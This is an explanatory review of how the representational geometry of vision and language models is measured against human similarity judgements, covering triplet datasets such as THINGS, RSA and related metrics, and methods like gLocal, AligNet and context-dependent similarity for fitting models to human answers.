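# The geometry of transformer representations and its relation to human similarity judgements

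## How a model's similarity space is compared with human judgements

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among the vectors that a neural network produces for a set of inputs. A network converts a photograph of a cat into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Photographs of a dog and a candelabra produce other points. If the cat's point is closer to the dog's than to the candelabra's, the geometry agrees with nearly everyone's judgement on that comparison. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning study how far this agreement extends, what kinds of training raise or lower it, and which features of the geometry correlate with it.

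Locke wondered whether anyone could find out that two people experience the same colour differently. Their experiences of red cannot be compared directly, but it is easy to check whether both people put red closer to orange than to blue, and psychologists have long worked with relations of this kind. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews this tradition and defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The two systems may be two people, a monkey and a person, or a network and a group of people.

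In AI research, "alignment" more often refers to whether a system's goals and conduct fit what people want than to whether its similarity space matches human judgements. These are different properties. A network could reproduce every human judgement about which animals, tools and faces resemble one another and still do harm, because similarity judgements don't include preferences about what to do. The two may be empirically linked, however. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that artificial agents with more human-like representations learned human value functions faster and took fewer unsafe actions while learning.

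### From an input to one vector

Most current language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image split into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. Each token starts as a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in a common small model), and all the vectors then pass through a stack of layers together.

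A layer has two parts. The attention part carries information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" a little earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at layer ℓ, for one token, as

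h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h is the token's vector, a the attention output and f the feed-forward output. The running total is the residual stream, a term that the review traces to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since every layer only adds to it, the vector has the same length all the way up, and one can follow the same input from layer to layer.

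Here, a representation is the vector of activations for one input at one layer. A single coordinate need not stand for anything by itself, which is one reason to look at distances and angles between whole vectors instead of reading coordinates one by one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that a concept's representation can be spread over many units to work by Hinton and others in 1986.

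Comparing a model's representations of sentences with human judgements requires one vector per sentence, but the model produces one for each token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common ways to get a single vector. The first is to use the last token's vector, because in most language models a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the entire text. The second is to average the vectors of all tokens, which dilutes anything that shows up in only a few of them. The third is to take the largest value in each coordinate, which preserves such signals but is sensitive to outliers. In that paper's tests on sentences about companies, the last token did best for environmental content and the maximum did best for social and governance content. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) finds that last-token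 vectors degrade sharply as texts get longer, because all information about early words has to reach the vector through a single position.

Vision transformers usually add a "class token" that corresponds to no image patch and use its final vector to represent the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced this design, compares it with averaging the patches' final vectors. Averaging performed very poorly at first, but only because of the learning rate. With suitable settings, the two methods work about equally well.

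Researchers must also choose which layer to compare with human judgements. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tested each layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier that is not a transformer. The match with human judgements improved with depth, peaked at the last hidden layer and fell at the classification output. A model's score therefore applies only to one layer and one way of making a single vector, and either choice may be responsible for a poor score.

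### How people's judgements become data

No instrument can read the corresponding vector from a person's brain, so psychologists infer the structure from behaviour. This inference is uncertain because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out in their review, two systems could give the same answers from different internal states, just as quicksort and bubblesort produce identical output by very different procedures. But researchers can still derive a similarity structure from behaviour, and they can compute one for a network too.

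The most direct method is to ask people to rate how similar two things are. Peterson and colleagues had more than 1,200 online participants rate pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). They used six sets of 120 photographs, one of them of animals. Each set contains 7,140 pairs, so ten ratings per pair came to 428,400 ratings in total. Such ratings have known faults. One person's 7 may be another person's 5, and Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) add in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that ratings on an absolute scale drift with the immediately preceding trials.

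In an arrangement task, people move pictures on a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they are. One layout yields many pairwise distances, but the screen limits it to two dimensions. Data sets from these tasks are small. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses two, each with 20 participants, one covering 118 images and the other 144.

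In the triplet task, people see three items and pick the odd one out, which leaves the two they think belong together. They don't use a rating scale. In the anchored version, they choose which of two items is more similar to a reference item. The answer is obvious for some triplets (cat, dog, candelabra) but not for others (knife, table, candelabra). It can also depend on the third item. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants treated chrome as similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but as dissimilar when it was tin. Researchers therefore average over many third items and define the similarity of two items as the probability that people put them together.

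The triplet method requires many judgements. The largest collection of triplet judgements is for THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects with ordinary American English names, from animals and food to tools and body parts. Covering every possible triplet, with one image per object, would take 1.06 billion judgements. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, collected about 5.5 million through the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, paying workers ten cents for every 20 triplets. They excluded nearly 15 per cent, from workers who answered too fast, too repetitively or with inconsistent personal details, which left 4,699,160 judgements from 12,340 people. These cover under half a per cent of the possible triplets, but the sampling was fairly even, and each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average.

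Participants were told only to attend to the object, with no definition of what makes an item odd. The triplets were also random, and three random objects seldom come from the same category, so the answers mostly reflect broad divisions (animal, food, vehicle) and give much less information about how a beagle compares with a terrier. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. A high score on THINGS is therefore limited evidence that a model matches human judgements within a category.

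People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can score. Suppose 25 people answer the same triplet and split 17, 5 and 3. A model that gives one fixed answer can match at most 17 of them, or 68 per cent. The average of this best possible share over many triplets is the noise ceiling, the highest score any model can expect. For the original 1.46 million THINGS answers, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the ceiling at 67.22 per cent, give or take about one point. Later estimates by Hebart and colleagues range from 67.67 to 68.91 per cent. Guessing scores 33.3 per cent, so a model that scores 50 per cent is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

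Disagreement between people could come from carelessness or from real differences in how they see likeness. Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplets twice within one session, and these participants repeated their own answer 86.34 per cent of the time. This probably overstates their consistency, since only 16 to 20 other triplets separated the repeats and some people will have remembered their first answer. Even so, it suggests that a good part of the gap between 67 and 100 per cent comes from real differences between people, which a model of "the" human similarity space averages over.

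### Scoring the agreement

With vectors on one side and human answers on the other, one needs a measure of closeness between vectors. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

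A triplet of images gives three cosines. If they are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra, then cat and dog are the closest pair because their cosine is the highest, and the remaining item, the candelabra, is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this item matches the human participant's choice.

This rule uses only which cosine is largest. It treats 0.8 against 0.3 exactly like 0.31 against 0.30, although people would probably split on the latter. To get graded predictions, researchers pass the similarities through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. The probability that cat and dog form the closest pair is

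p = exp(0.8/τ) / [exp(0.8/τ) + exp(0.3/τ) + exp(0.2/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. At τ = 1 the probability is 0.46, hardly more than a guess among three. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.99. The odd item is the candelabra either way, so temperature has no effect on odd-one-out accuracy. It matters a great deal for the probabilities. Cosines never leave the range from −1 to 1, and at a temperature of 1 even the most lopsided triplet possible (1, −1 and −1) gives the closest pair only 0.79. The softmax is also what makes it practical to fit a matrix to human answers, since the probabilities change smoothly as the matrix does.

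Ratings and arrangements come as a full table of pairs, and for these the standard method is representational similarity analysis, or RSA, which neuroscientists devised to compare brains and models whose raw measurements have nothing in common. One computes a dissimilarity for every pair of items from the model's vectors, sets up the same table from the human data, and correlates the two:

RSA = ρ( D_model(i, j), D_human(i, j) ) over all pairs i < j

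*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses ρ for Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the entries. Other work uses Pearson's, which also depends on their spacing. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of cat and dog as 2, dog and candelabra as 8, and cat and candelabra as 9, while the model's distances for the same pairs are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson's is 0.96 because the spacing differs.

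Procrustes comparison asks for more. It takes two sets of points, one row per item in the matrices X and Y, and turns or reflects one set until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

The minimum is taken over all orthogonal matrices Q (rotations and reflections), and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The minimum value measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection. Turning a map of Europe upside down would add no mismatch, but moving Lisbon next to Warsaw would. The method also needs coordinates for the human data, in the same number of dimensions. These usually come from multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them reproduce the dissimilarities people reported.

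A cloud of points also has properties of its own, apart from any comparison, and one of them is how many directions it spreads over. The covariance matrix of the points has one eigenvalue λ for each principal direction, equal to the variance along it, and effective dimensionality is

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

A cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 along three directions has an effective dimensionality (ED) of 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The ED is below 3 because one direction has most of the variance. Three equal variances would give 3, and a cloud along a single line gives 1. ED counts only straight directions, so points evenly spaced on a circle have an ED of 2, although one number, the angle, is enough to locate any of them. Their intrinsic dimension is 1.

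### What each measure ignores

Each of these measures is unaffected by some changes to the point cloud, as it should be. Attarian and colleagues explain that the axes of a network's space are arbitrary, because after rotating all the vectors of an image classifier, the matrix that multiplies them can be adjusted to undo the rotation and leave the network's output unchanged. A measure that changed when every vector was rotated or doubled would reflect an accident of training. The table shows which changes do not affect each measure.

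| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Shifting the whole cloud | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity and odd-one-out accuracy | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes distance, raw | unchanged | can change | can change | can change |
| Procrustes distance after centring and normalising | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
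| Effective dimensionality | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Fit of a linear regression from the vectors, without penalty | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The entries for RSA depend on which dissimilarity measure it uses, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. If RSA uses cosines instead of distances, it becomes sensitive to shifts. If it uses Pearson's correlation between two vectors, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in 2022, it is also no longer strictly invariant to rotation, because the correlation subtracts each vector's mean over its coordinates, and that mean depends on the choice of coordinates.

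Subtracting the same vector from every point preserves the distances between points but can change their cosines. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Attarian and colleagues object that Peterson and colleagues centred every feature before computing similarities, which changes the angles that the original classifier works with.

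A measure of similarity should not ignore every invertible linear map, even though a later layer could undo any of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that a measure that ignores both rotations and the separate rescaling of each feature must ignore all such maps. If 1,854 images have linearly independent vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one of these maps puts every image at a right angle to every other, with cat exactly as far from dog as from candelabra. A measure that could not distinguish this arrangement from the original would contain no information about which images are alike. A milder map, which halves the longest axis of a cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1, raises its effective dimensionality from 2 to 3. Researchers who fit a linear transform to human answers are therefore changing the geometry itself, and scores before and after the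 fit describe two different similarity spaces.

### Is human similarity geometric at all?

These comparisons assume that a space of points is a sensible model of human similarity judgements. Roger Shepard, who did much to develop multidimensional scaling in the early 1960s, thought that the mind represents things as points in a psychological space, usually one with few dimensions, and that two things seem more alike the closer their points are.

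Amos Tversky attacked this view in 1977. A distance has to obey certain rules, and one of them is symmetry: it is as far from A to B as from B to A. Human judgements break the rule. People may find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and Attarian and colleagues suggest why: starting from North Korea one thinks of the leadership, starting from China one thinks of the size of the country. Judgements also shift with whatever else is on the table, as with the chrome and the moonstone, whereas the distance between two fixed points does not care about a third. Tversky proposed to drop the space and compare lists of features:

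s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Similarity grows with the features that a and b share and shrinks with those that only one of them has. If α and β differ, the similarity of a to b can differ from the similarity of b to a.

Robert Nosofsky's reply, in 1986, kept the space and let its axes stretch. A context gives each dimension k a weight w, and the distance becomes

d(x, y) = √( Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)² )

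Which of three objects is the odd one out can depend on how much weight each dimension gets, as in this simplified example from *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026). On the dimensions "contains an animal" and "is a vehicle", a dog is at (1, 0), a canoe at (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart at (1, 1). With equal weights, the cart is equally far from the other two, so there is no odd one out. With a weight of 0.8 on the animal dimension and 0.2 on the vehicle dimension, the cart is closer to the dog, and the canoe is the odd one out. Swapping the weights makes the dog the odd one out. People behave similarly. When shown pictures of these three together with a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe.

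Born and colleagues built the idea into a model in which the context image determines how much each direction of the space counts. Odd-one-out accuracy rose by up to 15 per cent over a model without context. This is good evidence that context matters and that reweighting captures a fair part of its effect. It is weaker evidence that Nosofsky's theory describes the mind, because the model can stretch the space along any direction. Human attention, as they acknowledge, seems to be restricted to certain fixed dimensions, which a network's arbitrary axes don't supply.

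Reweighting alone does not explain asymmetry, because a distance with fixed weights is the same in both directions. The weights have to depend on which item is the starting point. Attarian and colleagues tested something close to this on anchored triplets of bird photographs. They predicted people's choices from a similarity of the form xᵀWy, where x is the reference image, and found that an unrestricted matrix W did better than one forced to be symmetric. The advantage held on photographs not used in fitting, although all the models did worse there. Tversky appears to have been right about asymmetry, which cosine similarity cannot reproduce because it is symmetric by definition.

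Fixed points in a space can account for nearly everything that is predictable in the THINGS similarity judgements. Hebart and colleagues fitted each of the 1,854 objects with a single fixed vector of 66 numbers. These vectors, compared by a symmetric rule with no adjustment for context, predicted 64.13 per cent of held-out answers, against a ceiling of about 68 per cent. The fit is this good partly because the task has no reference item and so cannot reveal asymmetry. When a network scores 45 or 50 per cent on the same triplets, most of the shortfall therefore comes from where it places the objects rather than from the geometric form of the comparison.

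## Fitting vision models to human similarity judgements

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 pretrained vision networks on the THINGS triplets. Most of these networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted how often it matched people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.099). AlexNet labels 56.52 per cent of ImageNet images correctly and matched 50.47 per cent of the human choices, while NASNet-L labels 80.77 per cent correctly and matched 51.68 per cent.

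The triplet format does not explain this. The same researchers made artificial triplets from CIFAR-100, another set of labelled photographs. Each triplet had two images from one broad category and one from another. Models' accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy.

### What moved the scores

Architecture had little effect on the score. Inception-V1, ResNet-50 and NASNet-L, trained with the same objective, scored 50.43, 51.02 and 51.68 per cent. The number of parameters also showed no relation to the score. However, the controlled comparison included only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet with a similar objective scored 42.02 per cent, but its training recipe differed in other ways too. The survey's result on architecture is therefore solid for convolutional networks but less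 so for transformers.

The training objective mattered more. Three ResNet-50 networks had similar ImageNet accuracy, 77 or 78 per cent, but different scores. The one trained with the standard classification loss scored 50.89 per cent. Another, whose loss compared images and classes by angle, scored 52.82. The third, trained with label smoothing (which discourages full confidence in the correct label), scored 45.78. Scores also varied among networks trained without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to pull together two altered copies of one photograph and push different photographs apart, scored 47 to 48 per cent. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which don't push different photographs apart, scored about 42, although they classify ImageNet images more accurately.

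Training data also affected the scores, though more data did not reliably raise them. Moving a medium-sized vision transformer from the 1,000-category ImageNet to a larger version with many more categories raised its score from 38.31 to 44.62 per cent. A giant transformer trained on about three billion images reached 53.94 per cent. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, scored 46.71 per cent in one of its largest versions, and among models of this kind the better ImageNet classifiers matched human judgements less closely. Networks trained on EcoSet, an image collection meant to bring models closer to human perception, did worse than those trained on ImageNet.

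Later work has mostly supported the survey on architecture and scale. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, a 2026 paper, also concludes from the literature since then that data and objective often matter more once other factors are controlled. The survey's claim about large and diverse data needs more qualification, because Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, got better agreement by making the training labels much coarser.

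They ran the ImageNet images through CLIP, found the three directions along which the resulting vectors vary most, and split the images at the median of each, which gave 2³ = 8 classes. They then trained a small AlexNet-style network from scratch on these eight labels. Its dissimilarities correlated better with the THINGS judgements than those of the same network trained on the usual 1,000 categories, and better than those of every pretrained model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. Training on the eight labels with about 1 per cent of the images was enough to beat the 1,000-category network trained on all of them. Coarse labels also worked for larger convolutional networks and for a vision transformer.

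The labels came from CLIP but hold at most three bits per image, which limits how much of CLIP's knowledge they could pass on to the small network. Mehta and Bonner also tried eight classes made by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor). These did slightly worse than the CLIP-derived classes but still beat the 1,000 categories.

The test itself is the more likely explanation, because a network that separates broad groups cleanly will score well on random triplets. Mehta and Bonner report gains in all ten broad categories they examined and for 82 per cent of individual objects. But each object's score depends on its dissimilarity to all 1,853 others, most of which belong to different categories, so a network could improve without getting any better at comparing a beagle with a terrier. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences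 Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises the related concern that the THINGS task encourages people to judge by meaning rather than appearance, which favours CLIP and supervised classifiers over networks trained on images alone. The survey's ranking of objectives therefore probably reflects, in part, how well each one teaches broad categories.

### The naive transform

Instead of looking for a network that already agrees with people, one can fit its representations to their answers. The simplest way leaves the network frozen and learns one matrix W and one vector b, which move every image's vector x to a new place:

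x′ = Wx + b

The similarity of images i and j is then the dot product of their new vectors, S(i, j) = x′ᵢ · x′ⱼ. A softmax over the three dot products in a triplet, at a temperature of 1, gives the probability p that the model assigns to the pair the person put together. Dot products have no upper limit, so W can make the model as confident as the data warrant, whereas cosines would limit its confidence at that temperature.

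The loss is the average of −log p over all n human answers:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p

An answer adds 0.22 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.8 and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Gradient descent changes W and b to reduce the loss.

If a network's vectors have 768 numbers each, W has 589,824 entries, while THINGS has only 1,854 images. W could therefore overfit those images, so the method adds a penalty, λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Muttenthaler and colleagues described this version in 2023 and call it the naive transform.

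A fair test also needs objects that played no part in the fit. If the researchers just held back some triplets, the same photograph of a cat would appear in both the fitting and test data. In the 2022 survey, which used nearly the same method without b, they instead used two thirds of the objects for fitting and one third for testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups. Three random objects have a 1 in 27 chance of all falling in the test third, so only about 54,000 of the 1.46 million answers remained for testing, and about 433,000 for fitting.

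On the held-out objects, the fit raised a standard ResNet-50 from 50.89 to 55.97 per cent. The models trained on image-text pairs and the giant transformer all ended between 60 and 61.5 per cent, whether they had learned from 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so the fit removed most of the differences among them. The same matrix also raised the correlation with two sets of judgements from people who had done a different task, arranging pictures on a screen.

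The plateau is still below the ceiling of 67.22 per cent and below the roughly 64 per cent achieved by VICE, a statistical model that fits a vector to each object from the human answers alone, without images. Because networks trained on data sets of very different sizes scored about the same, Muttenthaler and colleagues inferred that more images alone would probably not close the gap. The missing structure seems to vary by concept. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, while sports equipment and royalty-related objects were hard, especially from networks trained only on ImageNet. The team tried only linear maps, so the networks may contain some of the missing structure in a form that a linear map can't extract.

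### Why the fit can do damage

The penalty in the naive transform pulls every entry of W towards zero. A direction that helps predict the triplets survives, because shrinking it would raise the loss. But a direction that separates beagles from terriers hardly affects random triplets, so the penalty shrinks it.

For each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the nearest neighbour in CLIP's space before and after the transform. It stayed the same for only 12.2 per cent of the images. Graph convexity depends on paths through nearest neighbours, so it can change too.

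The naive transform can greatly reduce accuracy on other tasks. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier learns to sort new images from a few labelled examples of each class, here five. The transform lowered CLIP's average accuracy on such tasks from 67.71 to 47.62 per cent. Shrinking a direction does not in principle destroy the information in it, because a later layer could stretch it again. But five examples per class are too few for the classifier to learn which of hundreds of shrunken directions to stretch, and the penalty on its weights discourages the large weights that stretching requires.

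### The gLocal transform

A first repair changes what the penalty pulls towards. Instead of ‖W‖² it uses

min over c of ‖W − cI‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and c is a single scaling factor. The best c is the average of W's diagonal entries. Now a direction that the triplets say nothing about keeps its original length relative to the others. With a very strong penalty W becomes cI, which multiplies all vectors by the same number and leaves their cosines alone. (The shift b can still change them.) This version, the global transform, kept the closest neighbour of 73.7 per cent of images.

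The gLocal transform adds a term that protects neighbourhoods directly. For each ImageNet training image i, a softmax turns its cosines with all other images into a probability distribution:

q(i, j) = exp[cos(i, j)/τ] / Σ exp[cos(i, k)/τ], summed over all k ≠ i

At a low temperature τ, nearly all the probability goes to the few images closest to i, so the distribution is a description of i's neighbourhood. One computes it once from the original vectors (q) and once from the transformed ones (q′). The local loss is the average of −q log q′ over all pairs, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The full objective is

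(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

where L_global is the triplet loss from before and α sets the balance between human agreement and preserved neighbourhoods. An image far from i has almost no weight in the local loss, so whole clusters can move. The term would resist separating two photographs of oak trees, but it hardly matters to it whether the trees as a group lie near the animals or the furniture.

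The gLocal transform left 76.3 per cent of images with the same closest neighbour, only slightly more than the global transform did. To check the large-scale layout, Muttenthaler and colleagues split CLIP's 768 dimensions into the ten principal directions with the most variance and the remaining 758. The gLocal space resembled the naively transformed space in the top ten directions, but was closer to the original space in the rest. Fitting to the human answers therefore changed the broad arrangement of the images and preserved most of the fine detail.

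The table gives the results for the large CLIP transformer. The first row is odd-one-out accuracy on held-out objects. The next three are rank correlations with judgements from other experiments, and the last two are averages over several practical tasks. In anomaly detection, the system gets examples of one class and has to flag images that don't belong to it. Random guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

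| Test | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS triplets | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Arrangements, 118 images | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Arrangements, 144 images | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Ratings by Peterson and colleagues | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Few-shot learning, five examples | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

Preserving the neighbourhoods barely reduced agreement with people, and it turned a 20-point loss in few-shot learning into a two-point gain. The gains were largest when a broad category had to cover kinds of things absent from the examples. On Entity-13, a test of this sort built from ImageNet, few-shot accuracy rose from 65.34 to 71.94 per cent. In one anomaly test where the normal class had different subtypes in training and testing, the score rose from 73.69 to 87.11. Such cases should benefit if the improvement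 was in the broad layout.

The transform did not improve few-shot learning on the most fine-grained data sets for two CLIP models trained on a different collection of captioned images, and it gave little benefit to networks trained only on ImageNet outside the broad-category tests. A control experiment suggests that the content of the human answers matters. When the researchers replaced each human choice with a different object from the triplet, the transform either left performance on the practical tasks unchanged or made it considerably worse.

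*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that fitting quite different models to THINGS pushes them towards one shared geometry. High agreement with human judgements after fitting is therefore weak evidence about the original network.

### AligNet

The gLocal transform adjusts one matrix on top of a frozen network, and its human data cover only 1,854 photographs. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025), known as AligNet, changed all the network's weights. This takes far more judgements than researchers could feasibly collect from people, so they used a fitted model to generate them.

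The fitted model, or teacher, is SigLIP-So400m, a relative of CLIP. Fitting a matrix W to the THINGS answers, with the penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity, raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.24 to 61.7 per cent. THINGS mostly records one person's answer per triplet, so the data don't directly show whether others would have disagreed. VICE can estimate this because it gives each object a range of plausible vectors. Drawing 50 sets of vectors and averaging their predictions yields a probability for each of the three possible answers. The teacher was also trained to match these probabilities, so that it would strongly favour one answer for cat, dog and candelabra but spread its probability more evenly for knife, table and candelabra.

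Next, they ran about 1.28 million ImageNet images through the teacher and sorted the results into 500 clusters. Each new triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher supplies the three probabilities. They made ten million triplets, and adding more brought no further benefit on practical tasks.

Finally, they fine-tuned a range of vision transformers, the students, on these triplets. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

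KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The first term of the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's, which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.20. A second term penalises the student's weights for moving away from their pretrained values, which has the same purpose as the identity penalty for a matrix. On THINGS, the students' accuracy rose by 21 to 74 per cent relative to its starting value.

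### Agreement at different levels of abstraction

Because THINGS contains few comparisons within a category, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. It has three types of triplet: broad, with images from three different categories; fine, with all three images from the same category; and boundary, with two images from one category and the third from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority.

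| Triplet type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | One person against the others' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Boundary | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

The ranges cover the different students. The human ceiling in the last column is how often one participant agrees with the majority of the other four. Several aligned models score above it. This is possible because a majority vote partly cancels individual quirks and lapses, so a model can match the majority more often than a typical person does.

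Broad comparisons improved most, as expected if ordinary training neglects the large-scale layout. A classifier must separate tabby cats from raccoons, but its loss would be the same if the tabbies lay nearer to the raccoons than to other cats. In boundary comparisons, where two images share a category, the best classifiers had little room to improve because they were already near or above the human score. Fine comparisons improved for most models, the exception being DINOv1, a network trained without labels, for which the paper reports 62.92 per cent both before and after fitting.

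The THINGS participants hardly ever compared two members of the same category, so their answers probably contributed little to the improvement in fine comparisons. That improvement more likely comes from SigLIP, because the identity penalty preserved SigLIP's local structure and the students then copied its probabilities. Human answers had a much more direct influence on the broad comparisons.

The aligned models were also uncertain on more of the same triplets as people. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three similarities, which is highest when all three pairs are about equally alike, and compared it with how long people took to answer. On broad triplets, the rank correlation was between −0.014 and 0.184 before fine-tuning and between 0.479 and 0.506 after. They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models that accept images. These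 did about as well as the better pretrained vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the aligned ones.

Fine-tuning changed the distances between the networks' image representations in line with the hierarchy of categories. Images of the same basic category, such as two dogs, tended to move closer together. Images that share only a broad category, such as a dog and a lizard, moved somewhat closer, and images from different broad categories moved apart. For example, an ordinary classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which resemble them in texture, colour or background, but after fine-tuning they lay near other animals. Part of this change comes from the choice of triplets, since training on two images from one cluster and one from another already pushes a network towards tighter groups. But the groups also fit human judgement. Where an aligned model and an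 unaligned baseline gave different answers, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more with the aligned one.

The students generalised better too. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds. All the models improved on the BREEDS benchmarks, whose test images show different subtypes from the training images. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. It is hard to say how much human judgement contributed to these gains, because SigLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images and a student that imitates it could gain from that alone, especially a student trained only on ImageNet. The gLocal results are cleaner evidence on this point, because CLIP learned directly from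 human answers, without a second network.

### When similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each image one fixed vector, and its creators list the missing role of context among its limitations. Born and colleagues took it up in 2026, with the model behind the example of the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart. Their context is a fourth image, c, shown along with the triplet. As before, a matrix and a shift first move each image's vector, which they then scale to length 1. Call the result x̃. The similarity of images i and j in context c is

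s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ, with A_c = B_cᵀB_c

If A_c were the identity, this would be the ordinary cosine. A single linear layer computes B_c from the context image's own vector. B_c has 768 columns but 16 or 32 rows, so the similarity in each context depends on at most 32 directions of the space. With a deer as context, directions that separate animals from other things can count for more. The loss is again −log p for the human answer, plus two penalties that keep the first matrix and A_c close to the identity.

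The table compares similarities computed from the plain vectors, from the vectors transformed by a fitted matrix that does not depend on context, and with the full model. "Aligned" marks the AligNet version of a network.

| Network | Plain | Fitted, no context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
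| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT classifier, aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added roughly 7 to 10 percentage points in every row, a relative gain of 11 to 17 per cent. The abstract's figure of "up to 15 per cent" fits the aligned versions. The gain was about as large for aligned networks as for the others, so context still helped after the fixed arrangement had been improved. The ViT classifier needed AligNet's reorganisation as well as context, since without the reorganisation even the full model got only 53.9 per cent.

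A model with fixed vectors and a fixed similarity rule predicts the same choice for a triplet regardless of what else is on the screen. If people choose the canoe in half of the contexts and the dog in the other half, the model can predict at most half of their choices. The context model keeps the vectors but changes the rule with the context, which amounts to using a different point cloud for each context. A single similarity table would be at best an average over these clouds.

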